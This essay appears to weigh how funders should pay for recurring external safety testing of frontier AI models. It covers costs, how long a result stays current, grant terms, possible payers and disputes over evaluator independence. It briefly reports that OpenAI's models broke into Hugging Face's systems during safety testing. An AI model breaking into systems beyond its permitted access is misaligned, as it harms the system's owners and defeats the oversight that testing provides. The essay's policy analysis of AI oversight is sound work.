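Suppose a funder has $1.2 million to spend over five years. It could pay for one large study of ten models, with a trial with human users, expert red-teaming and a long set of agent tasks. Or it could pay for a smaller test and rerun it every quarter as a light round. Each light round costs $16,650 for ten models in the earlier budget.

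| Quarterly programme | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Building the test | $300,000 |
| New questions, at $60,000 a year | $300,000 |
| 20 quarterly rounds | $333,000 |
| Reserve for ten unplanned rounds | $166,500 |
| Storage, outside review and a closing report | $100,500 |
| Total | $1,200,000 |

Let us call a result current if the team has reported it and the tested system has had no safety-relevant change since the test. If changes occur at random *L* times a year, a result has a probability of e^(−*Ls*) of still holding *s* years after the test. With *T* years between rounds and a delay of *d* years before each report, the share of the period with a current result is about

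share = e^(−*Ld*) × (1 − e^(−*LT*)) ÷ (*LT*)

This comparison assumes that the large study takes six months to report and a quarterly round takes half a month. With six changes a year, as in the interval calculation, the quarterly test has a current result 40% of the time (0.78 × 0.52). The table shows how many of the 60 months would pass without a current result under each option.

| Changes a year | Months without a current result, large study | Months without a current result, quarterly test |
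|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.9 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 9.1 |

At six changes a year, the large study gives the funder a current result for an average of about three days. The quarterly test provides one for much longer, but still for less than half of the period. Rounds paid for from the reserve would cover some of the remaining time if the team ran them straight after announced changes.

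This comparison somewhat undervalues the large study because it assumes that every finding goes out of date. If the human trial shows that novices succeed at a dangerous task with a model's help, a cautious reader would assume that later models can help too, so the finding stays useful for years. Expert red-teaming may also find a jailbreak that no light round would. A funder that doesn't yet know whether a danger is real may do better to start with the large study. The quarterly test is a better use of money when the danger is already well established and people are relying on a safeguard to contain it.

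### What the grant agreement should specify

The agreement should keep the money for upkeep separate from the money for construction, or a building phase that runs over budget will use up the upkeep money. The funder can hold the money for reruns and release it when a trigger occurs, such as the quarterly date, a new model or a confirmed alarm. The team should be able to draw on this reserve without a new application, because few funders can approve a grant within the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

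The test also needs a retirement date, on which funding stops unless a review finds the test still within its limits for saturation, leaks and errors. Without such a date, a team has an incentive to keep running a familiar test. The closing report can serve as the retirement notice that San Joaquin and colleagues propose.

The team should store each prompt, answer, setting and token count so that others can rescore the answers after the provider shuts the model down. Answers that contain dangerous information need restricted storage. The funder should name an institution that will take over the archive if the team breaks up.

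The right to test needs to be in writing, since some providers' terms restrict benchmarking. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* adds that testing requires an account, which the company can restrict. The provider should also agree not to keep the test questions. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' express permission. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that its outside evaluators use API access with zero data retention.

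The right to publish should cover unwelcome findings. A developer can reasonably ask the team to remove details that would help an attacker, but the team should be free to say how much it removed and whether the omission affects its conclusion. The team should also be free to disclose that the developer ended its access.

### Who could pay for it

| Payer | Stability | Independence | Access to models |
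|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Budgets for several years, which a new government can change | No need for developers' money, but ministers may want to attract AI companies | Mostly by agreement; the EU also has legal powers |
| Developer | Lasts as long as the developer wants it to | Weakest, because the evaluator's customer is also its subject | Potentially the deepest |
| Philanthropic funder | Usually grants for a few years | No payment from developers, but donors may have stakes in them | Requires the developer's consent |
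| Fee or levy | Steady if a law sets it | Strong if a public body chooses the evaluator | The same law can require it |

The UK has the clearest published budget. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, that would raise the average to £90 million a year. Testing ten models every month would cost $1.5 million a year under the earlier budget, or about 2% of the original £60 million. A national institute can therefore easily afford regular retesting, even if secure facilities and human trials add a lot to the cost.

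AISI's access to models also looks fairly secure, though it rests on agreements, which are weaker than a legal right. DSIT's annual report states that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the right to evaluate a general-purpose model itself when it lacks the information to judge compliance or needs to investigate a systemic risk, and the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. This power is better suited to investigations than to routine quarterly testing.

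Politics can also change what a government institute does. In 2025, the new US administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. Another risk is that a public body comes to depend on AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab, compared with £100 million from the government. If the lab ever assessed those companies' models, it would need a guarantee that it would keep those resources even if the results were bad.

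Developers can give outside assessors information that nobody else has. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. A programme that depends on this kind of access can lose it whenever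 the company changes its mind.

A levy would avoid that problem if a law required both the payment and the access. If five developers split the cost of the monthly schedule for ten models, each would pay about $303,000 a year. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If each developer could choose its own auditor, auditors still wouldn't be independent, because a lenient one would be more likely to get the next contract. A public body could instead collect the levy and assign the auditors.

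Insurers might eventually pay too. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a profession of outside verifiers, which insurers need because they have no trusted basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. An insurer would want recent results because it could lose money on a policy priced using old ones. But it would care mainly about harm its customers had to pay for.

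### The dispute over independence

Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR has received much of the criticism. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

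Curi (2026) gives a more specific example in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing, and METR took part in the investigation. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it says it takes no funding from frontier developers. It also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

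*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that refusing developers' money doesn't settle whether an evaluator is independent. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests applying that test to a similar arrangement among oil companies, their investors' charities and environmental evaluators.

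People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, responded by pointing to the forum's independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then listed gaps in the standard. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

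Continued access matters most for a recurring programme, because every round requires the developer's next model. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control. It also rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with it and payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's own criteria also exclude evaluators that hold its equity. These financial restrictions cover existing ties, but a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back. A contract that guarantees access for several years, whatever the findings, would weaken the evaluator's incentive to please the developer.

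The critics worry about different errors. Bak-Coleman and Gyges worry that evaluators will be too lenient with the companies. Others object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI catastrophe, and presumably expect them to exaggerate risks. METR relied on Anthropic for access but still published its November judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, which is some evidence against the first worry. One unwelcome finding can't rule out subtler effects, such as a reluctance to investigate certain subjects. To help guard against both kinds of bias, a funder could pay two teams with different backers to assess the same model and publish their disagreements.

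### When a programme should not be renewed

Some tests aren't worth repeating, because a test with a blind spot, as Kaplan's had when the model reasoned step by step, will miss the same change every time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on tests of the finished model. Severe harm may occur while a company is using a model internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which these tests don't examine. Apollo has an interest here, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, because that break-in happened before release and no quarterly test of public models could have prevented it.

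Before renewing funding, a funder can ask for the test to be tried on a deliberately weakened system, as a cheap check also needs to be. If the test doesn't detect the weakening, the funder should pay for a better test before paying for more rounds.

Developers already run their own tests before a release, which makes some outside retesting redundant. OpenAI also brings in outsiders to evaluate models independently, review its methods and try out models in their own fields. Further outside testing is least useful when a developer publishes full results for the exact snapshot that customers use and an outsider has checked them. It is much more useful after launch, when a provider can change a classifier without publishing new results. Developers also decide when to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes companies engaging assessors at the times and depths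 most likely to give meaningful results. A funder with little money could therefore leave most release testing to developers and spend its own budget on the months that follow.

The money might also do more good if spent on incident monitoring, which can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, or on a new method, which may find faults that every existing test misses. These are better investments when the current test is saturated, when its results haven't changed for several rounds, or when nobody has acted on them. Unchanged results are a better reason to test less often than to stop, because a steady refusal rate may be what users of a safeguard need to know. If hospitals or regulators rely on the results, ending the series to pay for research would leave them without a replacement for years.

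A more basic objection is that regular testing makes it look acceptable to keep building dangerous systems. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies proceed until somebody proves that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. UK AISI considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, although it thinks they encourage companies to improve safety and help the public check companies' claims. The objection holds if officials treat a series of good results as permission to deploy. It is weaker against a programme to find weakened safeguards in products already on sale, because those products would stay in use even if the testing stopped.
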